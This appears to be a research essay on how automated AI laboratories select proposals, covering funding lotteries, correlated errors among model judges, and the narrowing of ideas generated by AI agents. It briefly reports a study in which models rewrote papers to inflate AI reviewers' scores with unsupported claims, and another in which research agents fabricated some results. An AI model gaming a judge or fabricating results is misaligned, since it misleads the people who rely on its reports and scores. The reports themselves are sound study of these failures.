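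The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! programme comes closest to a direct test. Between 2013 and 2021, a jury chose some of the vetted proposals and a lottery chose others. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (2026), the share of women and early-career researchers among grantees rose, and projects chosen by jury and by lottery did not differ in standard measures such as publication and patent application counts. This fits the view that the jury couldn't tell which vetted proposals would do best, but doesn't prove it, because these measures could miss a difference in rare breakthroughs.

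The British Academy has used a threshold and a lottery since 2022 for its small grants of about £10,000. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports more ethnic and institutional diversity among the award-holders. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying for the grants and winning them. In autumn 2024, the Academy extended the method to seed funding for early-career researchers.

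The draw itself may not have caused this change. In an analysis of earlier rounds, described in Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding*, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke found that random allocation would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography. The new diversity therefore probably came from a change in who applied. An automated laboratory would benefit this way only if its agents proposed different projects once they knew about the lottery.

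A German foundation for innovation in higher education has held a lottery before peer review so that reviewers don't have to read every application. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) examines three years of this scheme and also reports a lower estimated cost. The saving would matter less in a laboratory where a model can score each proposal cheaply.

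*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* notes that funders also hope to support a wider range of topics and methods. But the results from these three programmes cover the grantees' gender, ethnicity, career stage and institution, not how many kinds of research the lotteries funded.

### Randomising decisions that rely on machine learning

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a more general case for lotteries. They discuss models that help decide who gets a job interview, medical treatment or public benefits. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to a scarce good, and that a slightly stronger claim shouldn't completely override a weaker one. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first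 leaves the second with no chance of getting it. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

They also argue that predictions are uncertain, and that always following them means repeating the same mistakes. The problem is worse when many decision-makers rely on one model, because they all reject the same people.

Research proposals are not themselves owed fairness, so the fairness argument applies at most to the people behind them. The argument about repeated mistakes applies to the proposals directly. Suppose four laboratories receive the same proposals and each has room for a quarter of them. If all four use the same judge to rank the proposals, 75% are rejected by every laboratory. If each holds its own lottery, the chance that all four reject a given proposal is $0.75^4$, or about 32%.

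The main objection is that a lottery gives places to candidates who are less likely to succeed. Jain and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that a lottery is very unfair when claims are very unequal. For example, it could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance.

They propose partial lotteries, which fill some places by rank and draw lots only near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records by selecting the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Filling half the places by lottery among the people closest to the cutoff reduced the share of correct selections by only 0.8%. In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected results by about 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

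Another version trains 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all the models select gets a place, and the others enter a lottery weighted by how many models selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, with a loss of 0.2%.

These designs lose little because they follow the predictions except in close or disputed cases, but this also limits how much they could help unusual proposals. A proposal never enters the lottery if every version of a judge puts it far below the cutoff. Jain and colleagues have a separate method for people unlike those in the training data. It takes the places that these outliers would have won on predicted scores and allocates them by lottery among all the outliers. In the Swiss data, the outliers were 20% of the people and shared 1% to 3% of the places. The number of places for outliers still depends on the model,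 so if the model selected no outliers, none would get a place.

### Ninety similar proposals and ten unusual ones

Even a lottery open to every sound proposal picks each kind in proportion to how many agents submitted it. Suppose 100 proposals have passed a low bar, of which 90 are similar and 10 are unusual, and the laboratory can test ten. On average the lottery picks nine similar proposals and one unusual one. The probability that it picks no unusual proposal is

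$$\binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.33.$$

The table compares this with other ways to fill the ten places. True promise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds, the unusual proposals form one niche, and the judge makes no random errors.

| Rule | Unusual proposals tested, on average | Probability of testing none | Average true promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores, with a penalty of 1 on unusual proposals | 0.1 | 88% | 1.7 |
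| Ten highest scores, no penalty | 1 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Lottery over the whole pool | 1 | 33% | 0 |
| Lottery with five places for each niche | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Five highest scores in each niche | 5 | 0% | 1.4 |

The lottery removes the effect of the judge's penalty on unusual proposals, but it selects no more of them than an unbiased ranking would. Unusual proposals get more places only when the laboratory reserves places for each niche. The judge can then choose within each niche, where a uniform penalty doesn't change the order of the proposals.

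The last column favours ranking because the judge is perfect within each niche. If its scores correlated at 0.35 with true promise, the average would be 0.6 for the unbiased ranking and 0.5 for the five highest scores in each niche. With a correlation of zero, every rule would average 0, so using a lottery would not lower the average.

Reserving places also makes the result depend on how someone defines the niches. If the ten unusual proposals differ from each other as much as from the other 90, there are eleven niches. Drawing ten niches at random and then one proposal from each would give the unusual proposals 9.1 of the ten places on average. That would be a poor use of the budget if most of the unusual proposals had barely passed the bar.

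A lottery over the whole pool rewards agents for submitting more proposals. An agent that submits nine rewordings of one idea gets nine tickets. The laboratory could limit each agent to one ticket, but that wouldn't help if the 90 similar proposals came from 90 different agents. It could also merge near-duplicates before the draw, but it would need a reliable way to tell a rewording from a new idea.

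## Do model judges make the same mistakes?

Using several judges protects an unusual proposal only if at least one of them doesn't underrate it. People often confuse three claims about model judges: that they agree, that they share errors, and that they share a bias against unusual proposals. Only such a bias would lead every judge to reject all the proposals in the same niches.

Judges may agree because they are all right, or because they share an error unrelated to how unusual a proposal is, such as a taste for a certain style of writing. The table shows how much this matters in the ten-niche model. In each row, one judge passes about nine of the 100 proposals. The effect of style on a proposal's score varies across proposals as much as true promise does, and is unrelated to niche.

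| The judge's error | Expected coverage | Average true promise of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Taste for a writing style | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Penalty of 1 on five niches | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The taste for style gives the laboratory worse projects but doesn't affect coverage. The penalty lowers the average less but eliminates a niche. If the laboratory added a second judge with exactly the same error, the two would agree perfectly in every row, so agreement alone can't show which row applies.

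### How alike AI reviews are

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from reviews of finished papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. An AI-text detector had labelled 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and compared reviews of different papers. The AI-generated reviews were slightly more similar to each other than the other reviews were, with an average similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467.

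The difference was larger in a simulation. Baumann and colleagues picked 60 of the papers at random and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review them. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when models wrote them and 0.811 when humans did.

Some of this similarity is only in style. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646, against 0.470 for human reviews, and Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The gap between models and humans grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so boilerplate in the summaries can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that two reviews can use similar language to make different criticisms. They also gave both models the same prompt, which probably made the reviews more alike.

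In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the criticisms in reviews of the same paper, using a language model to list the distinct problems each review raised and match them across reviews. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so two reviews that raise seven and five problems and share one have an overlap of 20%. Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. Over the same period, the average number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

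Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. To measure the effect of style, Gusev had a model polish pairs of human reviews from before 2023, which raised their overlap by only 0.5 points. Rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what the reviews criticise. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the detector flagged 39.5% of the human reviews that a model had only polished. The results apply to a mixture of human and machine reviewing, not to model judges working alone.

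Two model judges that make the same criticism may both be right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. But the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were generally correct and well supported. The study also found that replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer hardly reduced the panel's diversity, because AI and human reviewers seldom made the same criticisms.

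The design of a reviewing system also affects how much its reviews vary. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a review diversity score of 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews, 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating agents, and 0.43 for human reviewers. *ScholarPeer* suggests that its agents' reviews vary because the agents search the literature and question the submission slightly differently on each run.

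### What the scores have in common

A filter uses the scores rather than the text. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. The models also gave higher scores on average, 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

A short calculation shows whether merit alone could explain this agreement. Suppose that a paper's merit, as human reviewers see it, is the only thing that any two scores have in common. The correlation between two models, $r_{MM}$, then depends on the correlation between a model and a human, $r_{MH}$, and between two humans, $r_{HH}$:

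$$r_{MM} = \frac{r_{MH}^2}{r_{HH}}.$$

Bao and colleagues calculated how often conference reviewers agree, and that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. If two models agreed only because both respond to what human reviewers reward, their correlation would be $0.15^2/0.34$, or about 0.07. The observed correlation is 0.49, so the models seem to share a response to something that human reviewers don't reward. That could be a shared error or merit that the humans miss.

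Sixty papers are too few to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.11 to 0.39. At 0.39, the same formula gives 0.45, so merit could explain nearly all the agreement.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. The average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 82% of the time, and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time. Human reviews were nearly four times as common, so the human averages probably drew on more reviews. The people who made the decisions had also seen the scores, so the result shows which scores the conference followed more closely rather than which better measured research quality.

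### Errors on questions with known answers

Shared errors are easiest to measure when the right answer is known. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on correct answers, which any two accurate models would have.

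One collection, HELM, contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. In the other collection, from Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

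In the Hugging Face data, two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company, which added 6.6 percentage points to their rate of agreement, or had the same underlying architecture, which added 7.6 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that in HELM, two models from different companies would match on about 60% of their joint errors if both had average accuracy, and on about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate. A laboratory that chose only the most accurate models for a panel might therefore get judges that make more similar errors.

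Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Some of this agreement may not reflect faulty judgement. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

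Kim and colleagues' data on job applications are closer to proposal scoring. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. But subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings creates a correlation by itself. If the human rater's errors vary as much as the models' and all the errors are independent, the calculated correlation would still be 0.5. The true correlation between the models' errors could therefore be much smaller than 0.65.

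Shared errors also lead a judge to overrate other models' work. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers instead of the answer key, that judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. A judge would likewise overrate an AI research agent's proposal that rests on a false assumption if the judge made that assumption too.

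### A preference for the same wording

Baumann and colleagues tested another possible shared error by instructing models to rewrite papers so that AI reviewers would score them higher. The rewriting model received a paper and its AI review but could not run new experiments. One rewrite cost about $0.25.

The researchers tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and with each reviewing model, more papers gained points than lost them. The rewrites mostly changed the style, adding hedges and words such as "robust". The few substantive additions were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more similar to each other.

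The same kind of rewrite raised scores from different companies' models without improving the science, which is good evidence that the models share an error. But the error concerns presentation, like the preference for style in the opening table. It would empty unfamiliar niches only if proposals in those niches tended to use wording that the judges favour less.

### Post-training and agreement in hiring

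Models may share judgments partly because companies train them in similar ways. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested two versions of ten open models, each from a different company. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the post-trained version had also learned to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

Each prompt contained a job advertisement and two applicant profiles, and the model chose whom to invite to an interview. The researchers changed only the name and graduation date on one profile, to signal different combinations of race, gender and age. They covered 76 occupations and ran each version of a prompt 20 times, placing the altered profile first in half of the runs.

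The post-trained models' decisions were much more strongly correlated than the base models'. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Bone and colleagues think the post-trained models agreed more mostly because they were better at using qualifications such as skills and college majors. But post-training also introduced a common bias against older applicants, whom the models became 3.6% less likely to choose. This shift appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

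The study separates agreement about qualifications from agreement about irrelevant traits, as a study of research judges would need to do, but it is only an analogy. In the experiment, age has no bearing on how well an applicant fits the job, so any effect of age is a bias. How unusual a proposal is may well be related to its chance of success. The researchers could also change a graduation date and leave the rest of a résumé the same, but nobody can make a research proposal more unusual without changing the project. Finally, the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, at 14 to 35 billion parameters.

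### Judges trained on earlier judges' reviews

Judges could become more alike if developers train new ones on reviews that older ones wrote. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, simulated this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it write new reviews of papers from 2024. They then trained it further on different mixtures of official and generated reviews, keeping the number of reviews the same, and tested each resulting model on 2,000 other papers.

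When the new training data contained only generated reviews, the model gave 11.2% of papers a score of 3, compared with 20.1% after training on official reviews. The share with a score of 6 rose from 33.4% to 40.0%. The model's three reviews of each paper were also about 11% more similar in content. A second round of training on generated reviews narrowed the judgments further.

These effects are modest and concern how much one model varies between attempts. Ho and colleagues didn't train models from different companies on the same generated reviews, which would be a better test of whether different judges converge. But in a filter, a narrower range of scores makes a small penalty on an unfamiliar niche more harmful.

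### Where judges differ

Models from different companies don't always use the scale in the same way. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the same instructions and the same 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as the more selective talks. Gemini's median score was 6 for rejected papers and 8 for accepted ones, two points above the medians of both other models.

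With a threshold of 6, Gemini would pass at least half of the rejected papers, while the other two models would fail at least half of them unless many scored exactly 6. So which company's model a laboratory uses can greatly affect how many proposals pass. But a model that gives higher scores doesn't necessarily rank proposals differently, and a laboratory could correct for the higher scores by adjusting the threshold.

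The study also found a weakness common to all three models. Each scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none scored talks significantly higher than posters. The human reviewers did, with median scores of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This suggests that the models are better at recognising acceptable work than at picking out the best. However, the humans had an advantage because their scores had helped to determine which papers became talks.

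Models also criticised missing comparisons with standard methods more often than humans did, while humans more often criticised computing costs. Demanding such comparisons could count against a new kind of project that has no established method to compare it with, but the study didn't test this.

Researchers also disagree about whether model judges favour text written by models. In *LLM-REVal*, model judges scored a research agent's paper above a human paper on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and below it in 26%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews in which differences in quality explained a similar preference. Quality is a less convincing explanation for the preference in *LLM-REVal*, because the research agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them.

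In *LLM-REVal*, the human papers that model reviewers persistently underrated contained critical statements about topics such as risk and fairness. The bias is against a type of content, which need not be unusual, so it only resembles a penalty on niche work.

### Tests of a penalty for novelty

No study here compares several judges' scores for research proposals that differ in novelty but are known to be equally promising. So the direct evidence for a shared bias against unusual proposals is weak. The closest studies use other kinds of text, vary only the claims of novelty, or don't hold quality fixed.

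The idea of a typicality bias in model judges comes partly from studies of perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that almost all the judges it tested preferred responses with lower perplexity, several more strongly than humans did. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar "familiarity bias" in GPT-4's ratings of summaries. Both studies used human ratings as a check on quality. But a text can describe a radical idea in predictable words, and the judges tested are old by late-2026 standards.

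Nik Khah and Bahreini came closer to holding quality fixed in their work on short stories, where they controlled for length and, in some analyses, for the judge's own opinion of which story was better. They found little change during training and no consistent preference for more or less predictable stories across the two model families. All the OLMo-2 judges leaned slightly towards the more predictable story and the Zephyr judges slightly away from it, but most of these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the differences were real and applied to research, combining judges from the two families would help.

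Judges seem to reward claims of novelty. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) covers 99,245 articles that British universities submitted to a national research assessment. About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases that signal novelty, such as "the first attempt". ChatGPT scored those articles 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. The articles may have been more original, so this doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores.

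An experiment by M. Li and colleagues (2026), which Kousha and Thelwall describe, comes closer to showing that. Language models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make their claims of novelty either more assertive or more cautious, and five model judges scored the results. Assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied by judge. These judges evidently don't penalize the language of novelty. But an agent could describe a routine project in the same language, so rewarding that language would not protect unusual projects.

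Machado (2026), which Kousha and Thelwall describe, did use research proposals. GPT-4o compared pairs from a set of 139 applications to the Austrian Science Fund and chose which deserved funding. Applications that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to be funded by humans, but not more likely to be chosen by GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o did not reward novelty as humans did, but it isn't evidence that the model penalised novelty. The study used only one model and had no independent measure of how promising the applications were.

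Studies of later influence don't settle the question either. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's references. Scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, had a correlation of −0.21 with disruption, compared with −0.09 for human reviewers. The same model predicted citations slightly better than the humans did. We would expect this pattern from a judge that favours conventional success. But the models' scores also had weak positive correlations with the study's measures of both novelty and conventionality, which is hard to reconcile with a simple dislike of unusual work. The comparison also didn't control for quality, so disruptive papers may have scored lower because they were less sound or less clear.

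For human reviewers, even the negative correlation is uncertain. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which used a different measure of disruption on more than 22,000 ICLR papers, found almost no relationship between average review scores and later disruptiveness. The most disruptive tenth included 10.3% of the rejected papers and 9.5% of the accepted ones.

A judge can also disadvantage unusual proposals by underrating their novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models avoided both ends of the novelty scale when rating research ideas, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found a pull towards medium novelty. Suppose a bold proposal deserves 9 for novelty and 3 for feasibility, and a safe one deserves 5 and 7. Both average 6. If the judge gives the bold proposal only 7 for novelty and scores everything else correctly, its average falls to 5 and the safe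 proposal wins. Judges that avoided high novelty scores would all make this mistake.

This error may be partly correctable. *Think-Probe-Respond* estimates a model's assessment of an idea's novelty from its internal activity while it reasons, then uses that estimate in the final answer. The method improved novelty judgments by 22.3% over strong alternatives and made them cluster less towards the middle. However, it requires access to the model's internal states, which companies usually don't provide for closed models, and it was tested only on machine learning ideas.

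Novelty ratings also depend heavily on the prompt. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six model judges and found that small changes to the prompt could greatly alter their accuracy, and that the effect varied by judge. A penalty that appears with one prompt may therefore disappear with another.

A direct test would use pairs of equally successful completed projects, one familiar and one unusual. Several judges would score the original proposals without knowing the results. If the scores were independent, about 250 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a penalty on unusual proposals of a quarter of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. About 63 pairs would be enough for a penalty twice as large. Sorting the pairs by niche would also show whether different judges penalised the same niches, but that would take many more pairs.

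## Is diversity lost at the filter or before it?

An archive may be narrow because the agents wrote similar proposals in the first place, or because the proposals became alike as the agents revised them. So even proof that all model judges penalise unusual proposals wouldn't show that the judges made the archive narrow. Three imaginary laboratories, each with ten niches to fill, illustrate the problem.

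| Laboratory | Niches filled by first drafts | After revision | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

All three end with the same coverage, but a better judge, a second judge or a lottery would help much only in the third. The first needs agents that propose different things, and the second needs a change in how its agents revise.

Losses at the filter and before it are hard to separate in a long search, because many systems show the surviving proposals to the agents that write the next ones. In the ten-niche model, half of the first batch comes from unfamiliar niches, but only 13% of the survivors do. If each new batch has the same mix as the last survivors, unfamiliar proposals make up 13% of the second batch and 2% of the third. Anyone who examined only the third batch would attribute the loss to the agents, even though the judge caused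 it.

### How narrow the first drafts are

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) analysed 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five language models across 155 research areas. It measured breadth as the average distance between the embeddings of ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields where the AI ideas weren't narrower. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers the agents had started from (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers citing those papers were (0.410).

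A final quality threshold can't explain the gap, since the study kept every run that produced a complete idea. If anything, the human papers had been through more selection before publication. But some of the gap may be stylistic. Baumann and colleagues found that one model's reviews of unrelated papers resembled each other more than human reviews did, and the same could be true of research ideas.

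One of the frameworks ranks competing hypotheses in a tournament, as Google's AI co-scientist does. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.563, slightly more than the 0.546 for ideas that a model wrote in a single pass without ranking. This is some evidence that a model judge needn't narrow the results. However, each tournament compared hypotheses that started from the same five papers, and every set of papers got its own winner, which is closer to local competition than to a global threshold. The tournament agents could also search for more papers, while the single-pass model couldn't.

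Mixing models would have helped only a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than two human papers.

What the agents read also affects diversity. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, models with reasoning switched on produced sets of ideas that were 17.1% to 24.5% less diverse when they received papers to read, whichever of five methods chose the papers. Three of the four models gained quality as they lost diversity. In reinforcement learning, ideas instead became more diverse but scored lower, mainly on feasibility. A team that tracked only average quality would probably give its agents the papers and never notice the loss of diversity. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that no novelty score for a single idea can detect that the whole pool is becoming less diverse.

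### A sampler that looks for neglected combinations

Artiles and colleagues tried to widen the pool at the source. Their method represents an idea as a combination of three of the 273 concepts they had distilled from papers on language models. One small model, trained on which concepts occur together in papers, scores how coherent a combination $S$ is. A second model, trained on authors' publication records, estimates how likely any existing group of researchers is to propose it. The sampler standardises coherence and unavailability as $z_C$ and $z_U$ and ranks the combinations by

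$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S).$$

With $\beta = 0$ it picks the combinations most like existing papers, and with $\beta = 1$ it picks those least likely to occur to anyone. The researchers chose $\beta = 0.7$ and kept the top 300 of about 3.35 million combinations. They compared these with 300 random combinations and with sets chosen by Claude and Gemini, either in 300 separate calls or in one long context that included the model's earlier choices. An idea counts as a near-duplicate if it shares at least two of its three concepts with another idea in the set.

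| Method | Vendi score of 300 ideas | Ideas with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 250.4 | 8% |
| Sampler | 225.2 | 51% |
| Claude, one context | 197.9 | 82% |
| Gemini, one context | 182.7 | 94% |
| Gemini, separate calls | 97.4 | 94% |
| Claude, separate calls | 56.5 | 96% |

Claude's diversity score was 3.5 times as high when it could see its earlier proposals, so the narrowness isn't a fixed property of the model. But nobody separately rated the quality of the ideas it produced this way, so quality may have fallen as diversity rose.

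In the human ratings, the sampler's ideas and Claude's separately chosen ones tied at 4.03 for overall quality, ahead of the random ideas and Gemini's. The sampler's ideas rated highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude's for coherence and promise. The sampler's ideas were four times as diverse as Claude's with no visible loss of quality, but with only ten ratings per method, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. Two of the paper's authors co-founded the research-discovery tools company that funded the work.

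The sampler is a shared judge with a global cutoff, and the 300 items it keeps are still diverse. A single ranking of the whole pool doesn't have to produce consensus if the score rewards what the field has neglected. Most judges of research proposals don't reward this.

### When agents discuss their proposals

In Chen and colleagues' discussion groups, diversity also fell before any filter. The researchers compared several ways of organising a group and kept all the proposals. Proposals from leaderless groups of early-career personas had a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. When five human annotators judged which of two sets was more diverse, they agreed with the Vendi score in 87% of cases.

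DeepSeek-V3, which was also the main model behind the agents, scored both sets of proposals for overall quality. The experts' narrower set averaged 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the other set. If both sets had to pass the same threshold, the experts' proposals would probably pass more often, and the filter would add to the loss of diversity that had begun in the discussion.

When all members of a group could talk as equals, senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones, so expertise alone did not cause the loss of diversity. Diversity also started higher when agents wrote down their ideas before the discussion. Ideas became more varied from round to round within a single discussion, but separate discussions kept arriving at similar ideas. A laboratory that measured diversity only within one group would therefore misjudge the diversity of its whole pool.

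Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the way agents interact rather than to the models. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), another survey, puts more weight on the models and suggests that clustering may be a structural property that adding agents can't fix. Both causes seem to contribute. The single-pass ideas in Tang and Yang's study were narrower than human papers even though no discussion took place, and Chen and colleagues found that groups built on GPT-5.1 tended to stay in one narrow region however they were organised. Yet changing only the structure of a group changed its diversity a good deal.

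### Convergence during the research

Artiles and colleagues also saw ideas converge after the proposal stage, when ten ideas from each method went through their automated research pipeline. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its ten final reports were. Gemini's count rose from four ideas to five reports. None of the sampler's ideas or reports were about interpretability. None of the ten random ideas were either, but one of the eight reports the pipeline completed from them was.

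No judge removed any of Claude's ideas along the way, so selection between proposals can't explain the change. The researchers think refinement moved ideas towards a familiar theme when they were already close to it. The sample is tiny and the count covers only one theme. But if the effect is general, it complicates the case for delayed evaluation. Developing a proposal before judging it allows time for an unfamiliar idea's merits to become clear, but it may also turn that idea into a familiar one.

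### Searches that score executed work

*Heuresis* (2026) bases its quality scores on executed runs, not on judges' ratings of written proposals. It compares six ways of searching for machine learning ideas: a greedy baseline, two methods with archives (MAP-Elites and Go-Explore), an evolutionary method with separate populations called islands, and two methods that seek out difference (Curiosity and Omni). The agents worked on pretraining language models, on reinforcement learning, and on making a trained model forget selected material, with 3,222 scored runs in all.

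The study scored quality, diversity and novelty separately. It rated novelty by how close each idea was to earlier work, and no idea was rated "Original". Only a few reached "Minor Similarity", and only one of those ranked in the top ten for quality in any strategy or domain.

The choice of strategy affected where results fell on the three measures, but no strategy expanded the frontier between quality and novelty, the set of results that no other result beats on both. Suppose one search finds an idea with a quality of 9 and a novelty of 2, and another finds one with a quality of 6 and a novelty of 5. Switching between them trades one measure for the other. Expanding the frontier would take an idea with, for example, a quality of 9 and a novelty of 5.

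MAP-Elites with measured quality is close to the setup in which a filter should harm diversity least, so the lack of original ideas suggests that the agents rarely proposed them. The benchmarks may also have favoured well-tuned recipes, which could explain why the more novel ideas scored badly. It would not explain why they were so rare, because the ratings cover the scored runs and not just the survivors. Selection could still have contributed indirectly by determining which ideas the agents built on.

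Execution alone didn't make the scores trustworthy. Among 1,628 of the runs, the researchers confirmed 40 cases of fabrication (about 2.5%), which they had to detect to keep the search on its task.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a similar shortage of new methods among agents that worked without a proposal filter. Seven models each attempted 36 long tasks three times, and an automated program scored the results. Model judges then reviewed each model's best attempt at each task and counted only three of these 252 solutions as novel approaches. This count would miss a novel attempt that scored lower than the best, so selection by score may have hidden some novelty even without a proposal filter. The study also found that experience from earlier attempts usually improved the next one but sometimes kept agents at a local optimum, which could also narrow later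 work.

### What Yield measures

*IDEAgent* (2026) aims for both quality and diversity while the agents are still writing. The agents repair and refine each idea over successive versions, guided by feedback on several objectives. To keep the ideas distinct, the system keeps a record of completed ideas, their earlier versions and rejected proposals, and compares each new idea with them. If a judge wrongly rejected an unusual proposal, the record of it could steer later agents away from that kind of research.

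The study's measure, Yield, is the size of the largest set of ideas that all reach a quality threshold and all differ from each other. With a threshold $\tau$ for the quality score $q$ and a limit $\delta$ on similarity, one way to write it is

$$Y = \max |S| \quad\text{such that}\quad q(x) \ge \tau \ \text{ and }\ \text{sim}(x,y) \le \delta \ \text{ for all different } x, y \in S.$$

In a hypothetical example, two judges score six ideas. P is too similar to Q, Q to R, and S to T. All other pairs, including P and R, differ enough.

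| Idea | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Second judge | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

At a threshold of 5, every idea passes and the largest set has four members: P, R, U and either S or T. Q has the first judge's highest score, but including it would exclude both P and R. Raising the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Yield with the first judge | Yield with the second judge |
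|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The ideas are the same throughout. The set looks more productive under the first judge at a cutoff of 7, and under the second at a cutoff of 8. At a cutoff of 6 the totals are equal, but the first judge's set lacks U and the second judge's lacks both S and T.

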